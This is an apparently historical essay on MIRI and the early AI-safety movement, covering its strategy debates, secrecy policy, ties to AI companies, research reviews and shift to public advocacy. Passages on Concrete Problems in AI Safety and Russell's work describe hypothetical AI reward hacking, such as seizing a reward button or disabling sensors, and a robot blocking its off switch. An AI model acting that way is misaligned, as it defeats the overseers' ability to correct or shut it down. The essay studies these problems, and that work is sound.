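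They also discussed Yudkowsky's writing, much of which Steinhardt found neither clear nor concise, and better at persuading than explaining. It had brought many readers to LessWrong, but he thought sceptical researchers would prefer Muehlhauser's posts, which were easier to skim. Muehlhauser said Yudkowsky had a different idea of clarity and wanted readers to grasp ideas intuitively. Both styles were useful, but MIRI was now trying to recruit researchers who distrusted the more exciting one.

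### Which disagreements could they have tested?

Karnofsky told Yudkowsky that neither of them was making a testable claim about why academics did badly at Friendly AI. He was too pessimistic. MIRI could have tested several of the disagreements within a year or two, and at modest cost:

| Disagreement | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Do newcomers lack self-criticism, or only practice? | Pay able researchers for 100 hours of work on Friendly AI and compare their ability to find flaws before and after |
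| Do academics need a crisp problem, or only a good explanation? | Send each version to half of a list of similar researchers, and compare the replies and the work that follows |
| Does cultural distance matter more than inferential distance? | Present the same problem as one of software reliability to some researchers and of superintelligence to others |
| Do mathematicians or machine-learning researchers contribute more? | Hold workshops for each group on the same problems and have outsiders rate the results |

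Rating the results would have been the hardest part, because the participants disagreed about what counted as progress. A mathematician's theorem about self-reference might have struck Yudkowsky as progress and Steinhardt as irrelevant. Self-criticism would have been easier to test. MIRI could have given newcomers designs with flaws that everyone at the meeting recognised, such as an AI that seizes its own reward button, and counted how many of the flaws they found. It could have done this without deciding whether Yudkowsky was right about anything else.

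Nobody could test whether a small team or a large field was more likely to succeed, because nobody could try both and compare the outcomes. The lesson of the Foresight Institute was also untestable, because nobody could observe what would have happened in the 1980s if Drexler had been more polite and had published his technical work first.

Yudkowsky and Amodei made predictions that a survey could have tested. Yudkowsky thought MIRI probably could not convince the field of AI of the orthogonality thesis, though success would not greatly surprise him. He was more confident that MIRI could not convince the field that human values are fragile, meaning that an AI that got 90% of them right might still create a world with almost nothing of value. Amodei said he would be surprised if the whole field did not accept that an AI could exist whose only goal was to make paperclips. Yudkowsky replied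 by describing someone at MIT who had asked why an AI's goals should stay fixed, and who thought of AIs as children who would go their own way and make the galaxy wonderful.

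## Whether spreading the ideas would speed up dangerous AI

Suppose Amodei was right, and MIRI could have convinced the whole field of AI that a machine might be far more capable than people and have no goal except making paperclips. Some researchers would have become more careful, but others might have noticed mainly the machine's capability and tried to build one. Every form of outreach carried this risk, because it is hard to explain why advanced AI would be dangerous without explaining why it would be powerful.

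The ideas could speed up AI in two ways. First, a theorem or an algorithm can help people build AI even if its author meant it only for safety. Second, the argument that AI will matter more than any earlier technology can bring talent and money to AI companies, even if it contains no technical information. Advocates can avoid the first risk by keeping their results private, but to avoid the second they would have to give up on building a field.

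Publishing spread both technical ideas and interest in AI. Rationality training produced no algorithms, but it brought able programmers and rich donors together and taught some of them that AI would decide the future. People who did doctorates in AI to work on safety also learned how to build it, and they could later decide to use that knowledge for something else.

### What the institute kept to itself

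In February 2011, the Singularity Institute's staff told Karnofsky they had doubts about patents and commercial products because they feared helping other people build AGI. He thought the benefits outweighed the risk. The staff disagreed, but said they were still discussing the question and might change their minds.

They were considering only whether technical work would speed up dangerous AI. Earlier in the conversation, they had cited as a sign of outside approval that a friend of their community had joined Google's AGI team and that another might follow. If the danger was carelessly built AGI, sending good people to an AGI team could do more harm than a patent on translation software. A sympathetic employee might also make the team more careful, but Karnofsky's notes record no discussion of either possibility.

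That December a LessWrong reader told Muehlhauser that he wanted a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI within 15 years, comparable to the standard works on causality and information theory. Muehlhauser replied in a video that he would love to see one, but did not want it to explain how to build highly dangerous AI. He argued that if a scientist created an airborne virus that could kill hundreds of millions of people, most of us would not want the instructions published where terrorists or hawkish governments could find them. Yet in the same video he praised the Polymath Project, whose members had posted their half-formed ideas on an open blog.

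These views are compatible if the dangerous parts of the subject are easy to leave out. They often are for viruses, since a doctor can learn to treat a viral disease without learning to manufacture the virus. AI is different if Yudkowsky was right in 2013 that 90% of the work on Friendly AI would go into rigorously building the parts of the system other than its goals. Nine tenths of a complete textbook would then explain how to build an AI, and a careless reader could skip the tenth about its goals.

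In the MIRI (2014) transcript, Muehlhauser thought one of the group's more substantive disagreements was whether researchers could work on most of the problem in public, or needed tighter security because somebody would use the knowledge to build AGI. But the 90% figure was a guess about a machine nobody knew how to design. Even if it was right, much of that work might be useless to a careless builder, who wouldn't need to meet an unusually rigorous standard.

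### The case for working in the open

Keeping research secret sacrifices much of what the advocates wanted from outreach. Outsiders cannot find the mistakes in a private result, students cannot read it and decide to join, and donors cannot judge whether it is any good. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a team is withholding dangerous results or has none. The institute was in a poor position to accept these losses in 2011, when critics were already complaining that it had little to show.

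Karnofsky also thought that openness could make people more careful. He said in 2013 that you can expect a lot of seriousness and cooperation once people recognise a technology as dangerous, and he suggested looking for historical examples. He wanted MIRI to convince machine-learning researchers that the danger was real, and to persuade them to be careful and to work on the problem. Amodei supported him with the example of DARPA, the US military's research agency, which he believed had for a time chosen not to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns.

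Yudkowsky answered with the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who had struggled to get his colleagues to take nuclear chain reactions seriously. Szilard needed a letter from Einstein to get President Roosevelt's attention, and Yudkowsky doubted that a president would still respond to such a letter. He thought governments could understand asteroids and global warming, and engineered viruses to some extent, but not nanotechnology or AI.

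Szilard's story is also a problem for Karnofsky's argument in a way that did not come up at the meeting. Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and his warning helped persuade the United States to build one first. Recognising a danger can make people cautious, but it also gives them a reason to hurry if they expect a rival to go ahead anyway.

People can also worry too much about speeding up AI. Amodei and Steinhardt belonged to a group trying to make science more honest, and Amodei had heard Yudkowsky say that this might be bad because it would speed up AI more than Friendly AI. Yudkowsky conceded only that this was a harder case to make than some others. The same objection would apply to almost any improvement in science, so it is not much help in deciding what to publish.

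### MIRI's private research

In November 2018 MIRI adopted a general rule that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", as its executive director, Nate Soares, explained in its *2018 Update*. Results would stay inside MIRI unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

Soares used two comparisons to explain when a safety result might help builders. One was interval arithmetic, which calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. If you know only that a number lies between 4 and 9, for example, its square root lies between 2 and 3. This method protects you from hidden errors but doesn't make the calculation faster. If MIRI's results were like that, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

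Probability theory was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though it cannot by itself pick out the cats in a set of photographs. A good theory of how to aim an AI at a goal might also lead to new ways of building AI, perhaps five or ten years later. Soares thought it was very hard to predict which ideas a result would lead to, so he favoured long delays.

Soares's other reasons for keeping research private had more to do with getting work done. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later reduced to a few equations. Soares thought most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations, and that MIRI's research was still at the notes stage. MIRI's researchers also reported shying away from ideas that might turn out to be dangerous. They thought more freely at closed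 retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a long approval process.

Soares admitted that machine-learning researchers were not using the theories MIRI had already published. That is a reason not to spend much time on publishing, but it also makes the danger look remote. He worried about what the ideas might lead to much later, and he accepted that this worry mattered less if AGI was close, because its builders would then have little time to use the ideas.

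He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess researchers, get feedback from outsiders, raise money, and work with the few people elsewhere who cared about the same problems. He still thought the policy would speed up MIRI's research overall, and that MIRI could leave outreach to the many other groups now doing it.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The team was looking for new foundations for AI that would not depend on gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments used to train neural networks. He did not know whether the team had carried out the project badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Most of MIRI's other research was also private, and staff warned that the published part was not representative.

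The policy of keeping results private did not drive away MIRI's largest funder. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, more than half of the roughly $7.4 million MIRI spent that year. The policy's effect on the research is harder to judge, because outside critics might have found a flaw in the theory sooner or might have wasted the researchers' time. Nobody outside MIRI can say whether the private results would have helped anyone build AI.

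AI companies, however, made enormous progress in those years with gradient descent and ever larger neural networks, without the foundations MIRI was looking for. A clearer example of safety work helping AI developers is a method that OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published in 2017 for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. The method later helped make chatbots useful. MIRI's policy could not have prevented this, since it applied only to MIRI.

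### How DeepMind found its first investor

MIRI later wrote that from about 2006 to 2012 it mainly tried to build communities and fields concerned with existential risk and general problem-solving. It had few technical secrets to guard then, but its events brought together people who wanted to build AGI, people who feared it and people with money.

DeepMind, founded in 2010, got its first investor through one of these events. Sebastian Mallaby tells the story in *The Infinity Machine*, his book about DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. The book draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby works. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, Hassabis and Shane Legg went to America to raise money, and Legg brought Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced them both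 to Peter Thiel, who invested. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce the founders to their first funder.

This is good evidence of contact, but it does not show that DeepMind would not have existed without it. Legg already wanted to build AGI. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, which he discussed with Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he tried to define intelligence mathematically in a way that would apply to any machine. That year he also argued with Yudkowsky online about whether anyone could solve Friendliness before the first powerful AGI arrived. The Summit gave him a place where a plan to build AGI did not sound ridiculous to investors.

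How much the introduction mattered depends on how hard it would have been to find another investor. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's book, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because few others believed in the idea. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. If it was mainstream by then, Hassabis and Legg could probably have raised money without Yudkowsky's help about two years later. But DeepMind itself may have helped make AGI respectable during that time, so the delay without Thiel could have been longer. In 2014 the founders sold the company to Google, partly because they were short of money.

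The founders also took the danger seriously. Legg told TIME that he used to bring up AGI and its risks to see how people reacted. Many found the subject "completely bonkers", and he wanted colleagues who were comfortable thinking that far ahead. He told Patel that trying to contain a very capable AI was probably not a winning strategy, so it had to have good values from the start. Yudkowsky had written much the same in 2001. Legg may have reached this view on his own, but he clearly didn't ignore the warning when he adopted the case for building AGI.

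### OpenAI and Anthropic

The main evidence about OpenAI is a February 2023 Twitter post by its chief executive, Sam Altman. As quoted by the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman thought Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He added that Yudkowsky had got Altman and many others interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

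Altman helped found OpenAI and should know why it was founded. But he was writing seven years later about a man who had become one of the AI companies' harshest critics, and he had an interest in suggesting that this critic had helped create them. The Spectator relies on the same remark, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Altman also did not explain how Yudkowsky had influenced the decision. The founders of OpenAI might have learned from him that AGI was possible and important. Or they might have feared that Google, which now owned DeepMind, would build it without enough care. In that case, his warning would have led another group to build the technology, much as Szilard's did.

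Dario Amodei knew the early advocates for about ten years before he co-founded Anthropic in 2021, but he disagreed with them about a great deal. At the 2013 meeting, he doubted that an AI would necessarily be dangerous just because nobody could see inside its statistical methods. He also suggested that many of the AIs that might destroy the world would fail first because their picture of the world would be wrong. We can't tell from this what he believed by 2021, after several years at OpenAI. He had heard the arguments early, but it would be wrong to treat him as a convert who then went off to build AI.

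The financial link is more direct. Jaan Tallinn, who was giving money to the Singularity Institute by 2011, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Someone the institute had convinced was now funding a company that built AI, presumably hoping it would be more careful than its rivals.

### Did the warnings do more harm than good?

Yudkowsky came to believe that OpenAI's launch had badly damaged humanity's chances of survival. If he is right, and Altman is right about Yudkowsky's influence, then Yudkowsky's outreach may have done more harm than good by his own standards.

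A common defence of spreading the ideas is that companies would have built AGI eventually anyway because it is so valuable. One commenter on the LessWrong post *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities* asked whether people would rather have AGI arrive with no warning or be warned even if that made it arrive sooner. But Yudkowsky could have warned AI researchers without introducing any of them to an investor.

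The date powerful AI arrives also matters, because it affects how much safety research people can do first. Suppose that without the early advocates, it would have arrived in 2035, and 200 people would have worked on safety from 2030, for a total of 1,000 years of work. With the advocates, suppose it arrives in 2030, but an average of 100 people have worked on safety since 2015. That makes 1,500 years of work, so the advocates did good despite bringing AI forward by five years. But if those 200 people would have started in 2025 without the advocates, they would have done 2,000 years of work by 2035, and the advocates did harm. I invented these numbers only to show that whether the advocates did good or harm could depend on when other people would have noticed the problem.

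Another defence is that someone was going to lead the field, and it was better for that to be someone who had heard the warnings. Hassabis is a good test because he heard them early and became very influential. In a conversation published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said the broad outline of his 2010 plan had gone "unbelievably well, perhaps". But according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), he told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward. Safety had been a formal condition of DeepMind's sale to Google, but competition made it hard for one company to slow down alone.

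According to the LessWrong post about Mallaby's book, around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much AI would improve with scale, and fell behind for a while. A cautious company can set the pace only while it is ahead. Each new group of founders could reasonably believe they would be more careful than whoever was leading, but by starting another company they gave everyone else a reason to hurry. This is a more serious charge against the early advocates than the claim that they gave away technical secrets, because it applies even if the founders were sincere about safety.

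MIRI has since returned to persuasion. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) reported that it had scaled back its ambitions for alignment research, was hiring communications specialists and governance researchers, and was preparing a book. Its arguments could still convince a reader that superhuman AI is worth investing in, but they are much less likely to speed up AI now than in 2010, because investors no longer need MIRI to tell them this.

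## How the ideas entered machine-learning research after 2013

When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014, fewer than five people worked full-time on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Nate Soares, Muehlhauser's successor as head of MIRI, gave this figure a year later in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015). During that year, Elon Musk gave $10 million for research, computer science professors competed for the money, and the organisers of two major AI conferences added safety to their programmes.

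### A book and a private conference

Bostrom called his subject the control problem, or how people could keep a superintelligent machine from doing things they would never have wanted. His single academic book covered much of what Yudkowsky had discussed as Friendly AI, without requiring readers to study human reasoning first. It kept the extreme scenarios and contained little that a machine-learning researcher could test on a computer. Many of its best-known admirers ran companies. Musk, Sam Altman and Bill Gates all cited it, and Gates said he did not "understand why some people are not concerned".

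AI researchers joined in larger numbers after a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The physicist Max Tegmark and the new Future of Life Institute brought together about 80 people from AI, economics, law and ethics, and Jaan Tallinn helped pay for it. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the scientific committee included all three founders of DeepMind, as well as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. AI researchers were therefore among the hosts, unlike at most of the Singularity Institute's events.

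The session on the intelligence explosion came on the second afternoon, after sessions on jobs and on how to build human-level AI. Yudkowsky sat on its panel with Shane Legg. The organisers barred journalists and promised that nobody would share a speaker's remarks without permission. This probably helped participants speak openly. In a public question-and-answer session the following year, MIRI (2016) reported that several AI researchers, some of them prominent, had largely agreed with the concerns for some time but had felt uncomfortable saying so.

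Soares had arrived at the conference expecting to argue that superintelligent machines posed a serious risk, and was surprised by how quickly people agreed that there was work to do. He had reason to welcome that agreement, and people who attend a conference on AI's future are not typical of their field. But GiveWell staff had also noticed a change. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* explains that they had been trying to find out why the arguments had attracted so little interest from computer scientists, and that they paused the inquiry when they heard about the conference.

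Participants and others then signed an open letter calling for research on how to get the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. According to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January. They included Russell, Norvig, DeepMind's founders and the president of AAAI (the main scientific society for AI), as well as Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser.

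The letter's subject was "robust and beneficial" AI, so a researcher could sign it without believing in an intelligence explosion. Steinhardt had recommended this approach to Muehlhauser a year earlier. The broad wording brought in more people, but it also makes a signature weak evidence that the signatory worried about superintelligence. The twelve-page list of research priorities attached to the letter still included MIRI's ideas and cites its work extensively.

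### The first grants for academics

Musk's gift gave researchers a practical reason to work on AI safety. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the resulting grants as the first explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on the subject. Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the roughly $6 million on offer because its staff thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Dario Amodei helped them review the first round.

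Three of the winning projects were about how an AI could learn people's preferences by watching their behaviour. Thomas Dietterich, the AAAI president, was funded to work on systems that notice when they are in an unfamiliar situation, and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon to work on systems that explain their decisions. Benja Fallenstein won a grant for MIRI's research. Other winners planned to study autonomous weapons or the effect of AI on the economy. Yudkowsky had feared that academics would take the money and ignore the original problem, as they had with nanotechnology. Some of the grants went to related subjects, but others went to versions of problems he had been describing for years.

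The competition's organisers told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. GiveWell thought this might partly explain why the winners included rather little work on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. This weakness matters more in hindsight because AI companies went on to build their most capable systems with deep learning.

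### Stuart Russell and the off switch

Russell gave one of the opening talks in Puerto Rico, became an adviser to MIRI in 2015, and spoke alongside Soares at a Washington think tank. By 2016 he was leading a new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. He published *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers, in 2019.

Russell presented the problem as a mistake in how AI researchers defined success. They usually gave a machine a fixed objective and judged it by how well it achieved that objective. He argued that this becomes dangerous as machines grow more capable, because the objective will leave out things people care about. He still wrote about superintelligence, but his argument did not depend on self-rewriting programs or theorems about proof, and AI researchers would recognise the practice he criticised.

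His group instead proposed a machine that tries to satisfy a person's preferences while being unsure what they are. This offers a partial answer to the shutdown problem that Yudkowsky and Steinhardt had discussed in 2013. Suppose a robot is unsure whether its owner wants what it is about to do. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the action would be worth 10 points to the owner and a 30% chance that it would do 20 points of damage. If the robot blocks its off switch and goes ahead, the expected result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 point. If it leaves the switch alone and the owner presses it only when the action would be harmful, the expected result is 0.7 × 10, or 7 points. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, which Yudkowsky's block-stacking AI lacked.

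The reason disappears if the robot becomes certain about what its owner wants, and it weakens if the owner often presses the switch by mistake. Still, graduate students could put this version of the problem into equations and extend it. MIRI had presented its own paper on the subject, which it called "corrigibility", meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it, at an AAAI workshop in January 2015. *2015 in review* (Bourgon, 2016) reported that MIRI had since made only limited progress on it, and gave the work of Russell's group as one reason for optimism.

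### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In 2013 Amodei told Yudkowsky that academics could do the rest if someone explained in plain English what the problem was and why it mattered. Three years later he tried to do this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which described five ways a machine-learning system could cause an accident, using an office-cleaning robot as the example. Its six authors, who included Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

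Most of the five problems resemble something the early advocates had worried about:

| Problem | In the cleaning robot | An earlier worry it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is quicker | An AI turns the solar system into computers to solve a mathematical problem |
| Reward hacking | It disables its vision so that it finds no mess | An AI seizes its own reward button |
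| Scalable oversight | It must tell a sweet wrapper from a lost phone without asking about every object | An AI must learn values that nobody can write down in full |
| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | Nobody can rehearse an intelligence explosion |
| Distributional shift | It cleans an office with harsh chemicals that worked in a factory | An AI behaves well only until its situation changes |

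The comparison in the last column is loose, except for reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues themselves link to the older idea. The first two problems come from giving the system the wrong objective. Scalable oversight concerns an objective that is right but takes too many resources to check often. In the last two problems, the objective is right, but the system goes wrong because of what it has or hasn't learned.

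For each problem, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed first steps and explained how they could fail, so a student who read it would know what to try next and which answers were already inadequate. To prevent side effects, for example, a programmer might penalise a robot for every change to the room since it started. But then the robot would also try to stop other people from changing anything. The programmer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but this fails when doing nothing is dangerous, such as when the robot is carrying a heavy box. A third idea is to penalise the robot for having influence, using a standard measure of how many different outcomes an agent can bring about. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as one bit of influence, the same as a light switch.

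Amodei and colleagues left out superintelligence. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents, and that invoking them can lead to imprecise speculation. They called MIRI's work more philosophical than their own and noted that MIRI had not focused much on modern machine learning. They expected their research to help with both short-term and long-term risks.

The main reason to doubt this translation of safety concerns into machine-learning problems is that a method that stops a robot from breaking vases may do nothing about an AI that understands its overseers well enough to deceive them. But Amodei and colleagues never claimed to have covered every danger, and researchers could run experiments on their five problems straight away, which they could not do with Friendly AI.

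In 2016, MIRI's staff suggested that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published that year, might mark the point at which AI researchers became comfortable talking about safety. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems in that paper into small computer games in which an agent moves around a grid. The two learning algorithms it tested became good at earning the visible reward but failed when that reward did not fully describe what the designers wanted. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the 2016 list of problems to introduce AI safety, alongside a later survey with a wider scope that includes monitoring and effects on society.

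### MIRI's own attempt at academic research

MIRI published its technical agenda just as interest was growing, and wrote six papers for it to prepare for the Puerto Rico conference, according to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*. The agenda covered highly reliable reasoning, ways to specify the right values, and ways to limit the damage if the reasoning or the values turned out wrong. During 2015 the research team grew from three people to six. MIRI also ran six summer workshops and worked with CFAR on a summer programme for mathematicians and computer scientists.

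MIRI, which had no papers in established journals in early 2011, had a respectable list of conference papers by 2016. Fallenstein and the Cambridge computer scientist Ramana Kumar presented a machine-checked result about self-reference at a conference on theorem proving. In 2016 MIRI researchers and associates had two papers at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a well-regarded venue. One, on AI systems that people can safely interrupt, was by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, who was based at FHI and worked with MIRI.

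MIRI's best-known result of these years was logical induction. Scott Garrabrant came up with the idea, and he and four colleagues published it in September 2016. It deals with uncertainty about facts that a reasoner could in principle work out. Ordinary probability theory gives a probability of 1 to anything that follows from what you already know, so it requires you to be certain of the trillionth digit of π even if you have never calculated it.

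A more realistic reasoner's probabilities should respect logic, so that the chances of an unknown digit of π being 3 and of it being 7 add up to no more than 100%. They should also reflect patterns, so that after seeing many digits of π, the reasoner gives each possible value of the unknown digit about a 10% chance. MIRI's researchers had found a method for meeting each requirement by early 2016, but the two methods seemed incompatible.

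Garrabrant combined them by treating probabilities as prices in a market. Simple programs act as traders, buying and selling shares in mathematical statements. If the price of "the trillionth digit is 7" is 30%, a program that uses the fact that each digit appears a tenth of the time can profit by selling such shares, so the price has to fall. The algorithm adjusts prices so that no such trader can keep making money forever without risking large losses.

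The result also bears on the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty an AI has in trusting a successor that reasons as it does. A logical inductor can believe that if its future self is confident of something, it is probably true, although it cannot conclude that whatever its future self proves is true. Christiano had suggested in 2013 that using probabilities might avoid the obstacle in roughly this way.

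The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the work was important. Soares was delighted, but said it was one step towards understanding good reasoning, not itself a tool for aligning AI. The algorithm needs far too much computing power to be practical.

### Open Philanthropy's verdict

Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that he could not judge MIRI's technical ability. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which he now ran, tried to judge it. MIRI chose five of its best results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked for work mostly by newer staff, partly to see what another new researcher might add. Four technical advisers and eight academics, seven of them professors, wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, who managed Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and everyone except the academics then met for a day to discuss it.

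Most reviewers found the work difficult enough to be real research but unimpressive. The advisers compared the five results together to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They made an exception for the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. They also strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

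All four advisers, Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and Chris Olah, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They knew the subject better than almost anyone, but they had just published a different plan for the same field and were likely to prefer their own. The academics, who had no such plan, were also mostly unimpressed. Christiano, who had worked with MIRI and thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic of the four.

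Of the five people who had argued about strategy in October 2013, Amodei and Steinhardt were now reviewing MIRI's work, and Karnofsky was helping to decide on its grant. Muehlhauser had joined GiveWell's staff in 2015, and only Yudkowsky was still at MIRI.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. In explaining the grant, its staff said that their judgement might be wrong, that MIRI would bring more people and unusual ideas into the field, and that MIRI deserved credit for describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001. They also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid to be associated with it.

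In 2017 Dewey gave MIRI's main line of research only about a 10% chance of being very helpful. One of his reasons was that it had few strong advocates among AI researchers, including those who cared about alignment. He accepted that MIRI's distance from academia could explain some of this. But the reviewers had described the papers accurately and praised one, so he doubted they had simply misunderstood. Researchers at Russell's centre were also glad to work on other problems MIRI had proposed, such as corrigibility.

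Dewey found one piece of evidence against his own argument. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory work was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers advocated it, so good work from MIRI could fail to win over the relevant experts.

A few months later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. One of the two main stated reasons was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom the field considered outstanding. Open Philanthropy's staff were still sceptical of MIRI's research overall, but now thought it had a real chance of being extremely valuable. That one review made so much difference shows how few people were both qualified to judge the work and willing to read it.

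### How MIRI answered

Before the reviews arrived, Soares predicted in writing that most outside reviewers would find the papers neither good nor bad, because they would not see why MIRI cared about the problems. He published his forecasts and his replies to the reviews in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016). He was broadly right, but the Fallenstein and Kumar paper, which he had given only a 10% chance of a good outside review, did best.

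MIRI also said in advance that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If that was right, the reviews were weak evidence for or against the research, and a donor would have to rely on MIRI's own judgement or spend months learning the subject.

Yudkowsky thought the reviewers might be looking for the wrong thing. To him, progress mostly meant seeing clearly that a problem, such as the shutdown problem, was open. He expected the final solutions to have such simple cores that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that", and he thought a difficult proof usually meant MIRI was still confused. This is a sensible description of some scientific progress, but it makes progress very hard for outsiders to recognise.

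One academic reviewer wrote that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". Soares replied that MIRI looked for easy results where computer scientists did not normally look, since established researchers would find the rest without help. He agreed that two of the reviewed papers were not very interesting on their own, but said they were valuable because the conflict between them led to logical induction.

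Soares traced the larger disagreement to two questions. He thought it would be much harder than the advisers did to make a very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought basic research could change what kind of AI people built first. He compared early design mistakes to a small decision in the 1970s about how the programming language C stores text, which still causes security holes. His second belief has not held up well so far, because companies kept building larger neural networks. His first belief may still be right, and if it is, companies have built the kind of AI he considered hardest to make safe.

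### Posts, papers and a missing step in a proof

The review revived the argument over publishing in journals. In 2015, MIRI's researchers and collaborators had written 139 posts on a new forum for technical work, far more than they published as papers. MIRI's staff defended this in 2016 by saying that they deliberately chose problems academics would neglect and approached them from unusual angles, so the results did not fit well in existing journals. MIRI's researchers did not have to teach, apply for most grants or publish to keep their jobs. Soares thought they had spent too much of the year writing up results.

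A critic replied to a MIRI appeal for donations that the organisation spent about $2 million a year and had little to show for it by almost any outside measure, including academic endorsements and collaborations. The critic could believe that some good work is hard to appreciate, but not that even experts needed long conversations with MIRI to see its value. The critic lost a $1,000 bet with Carl Shulman that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable.

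One of the reviews is a good argument for formal publication. An academic found gaps in the proof of a paper's main theorem and wrote that nobody could yet establish whether the result was valid, though it could probably be repaired. Soares had not expected this complaint. He conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. The paper had been online for months, but finding the problem took a reviewer with the right training and an obligation to check every line.

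*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests that informal writing is better used to develop ideas for later research papers. Two of its authors had earlier written informally about safety, and the group credited those pieces with inspiring parts of the paper. The paper then presented the ideas with the experiments and references that machine-learning researchers expected. Something similar happened with the Polymath Project.

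People were still arguing about this in January 2024, when MIRI announced a new strategy on forums. One reader asked how an organisation that wanted to convince governments could keep publishing its main views as LessWrong posts instead of journal articles. Another replied that academic publishing was ten to a hundred times slower than the media, and that posts reached decision-makers surprisingly often through personal contacts. A third thought that this was no advantage if the posts were wrong, since experts judge a journal article, while anyone can vote for a blog post because it sounds convincing. The reader also pointed out that MIRI had held its views for decades, long enough to get them through peer review.

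Blogs are a good place to respond to a new AI model or a proposed law because posting is fast, but speed is a poor reason to leave a twenty-year-old argument there. People who work on AI safety already read both blogs and research papers, so the choice hardly matters for reaching them.

### Why MIRI turned to the public

The MIRI strategy that started this exchange put policy and communications ahead of research. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, wrote that alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI would therefore try to persuade governments to make an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years.

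MIRI had lost hope in its own research programme by 2020, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI language models behind ChatGPT, were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. But public and political interest in AI risk encouraged MIRI. In 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide ban on training the largest models, and the article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI's staff had assumed for years that politicians could not take such a scenario seriously, and Yudkowsky had said so to Karnofsky in 2013.

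At least one person at MIRI disagreed with the new priorities. They thought research was still MIRI's greater strength, and that MIRI should aim technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, at government scientists and decision-makers in AI companies. They considered an academic consensus on the risks a more realistic goal than major regulation within one to three years. Karnofsky had wanted something similar in 2013. Yudkowsky and Soares later published a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025.

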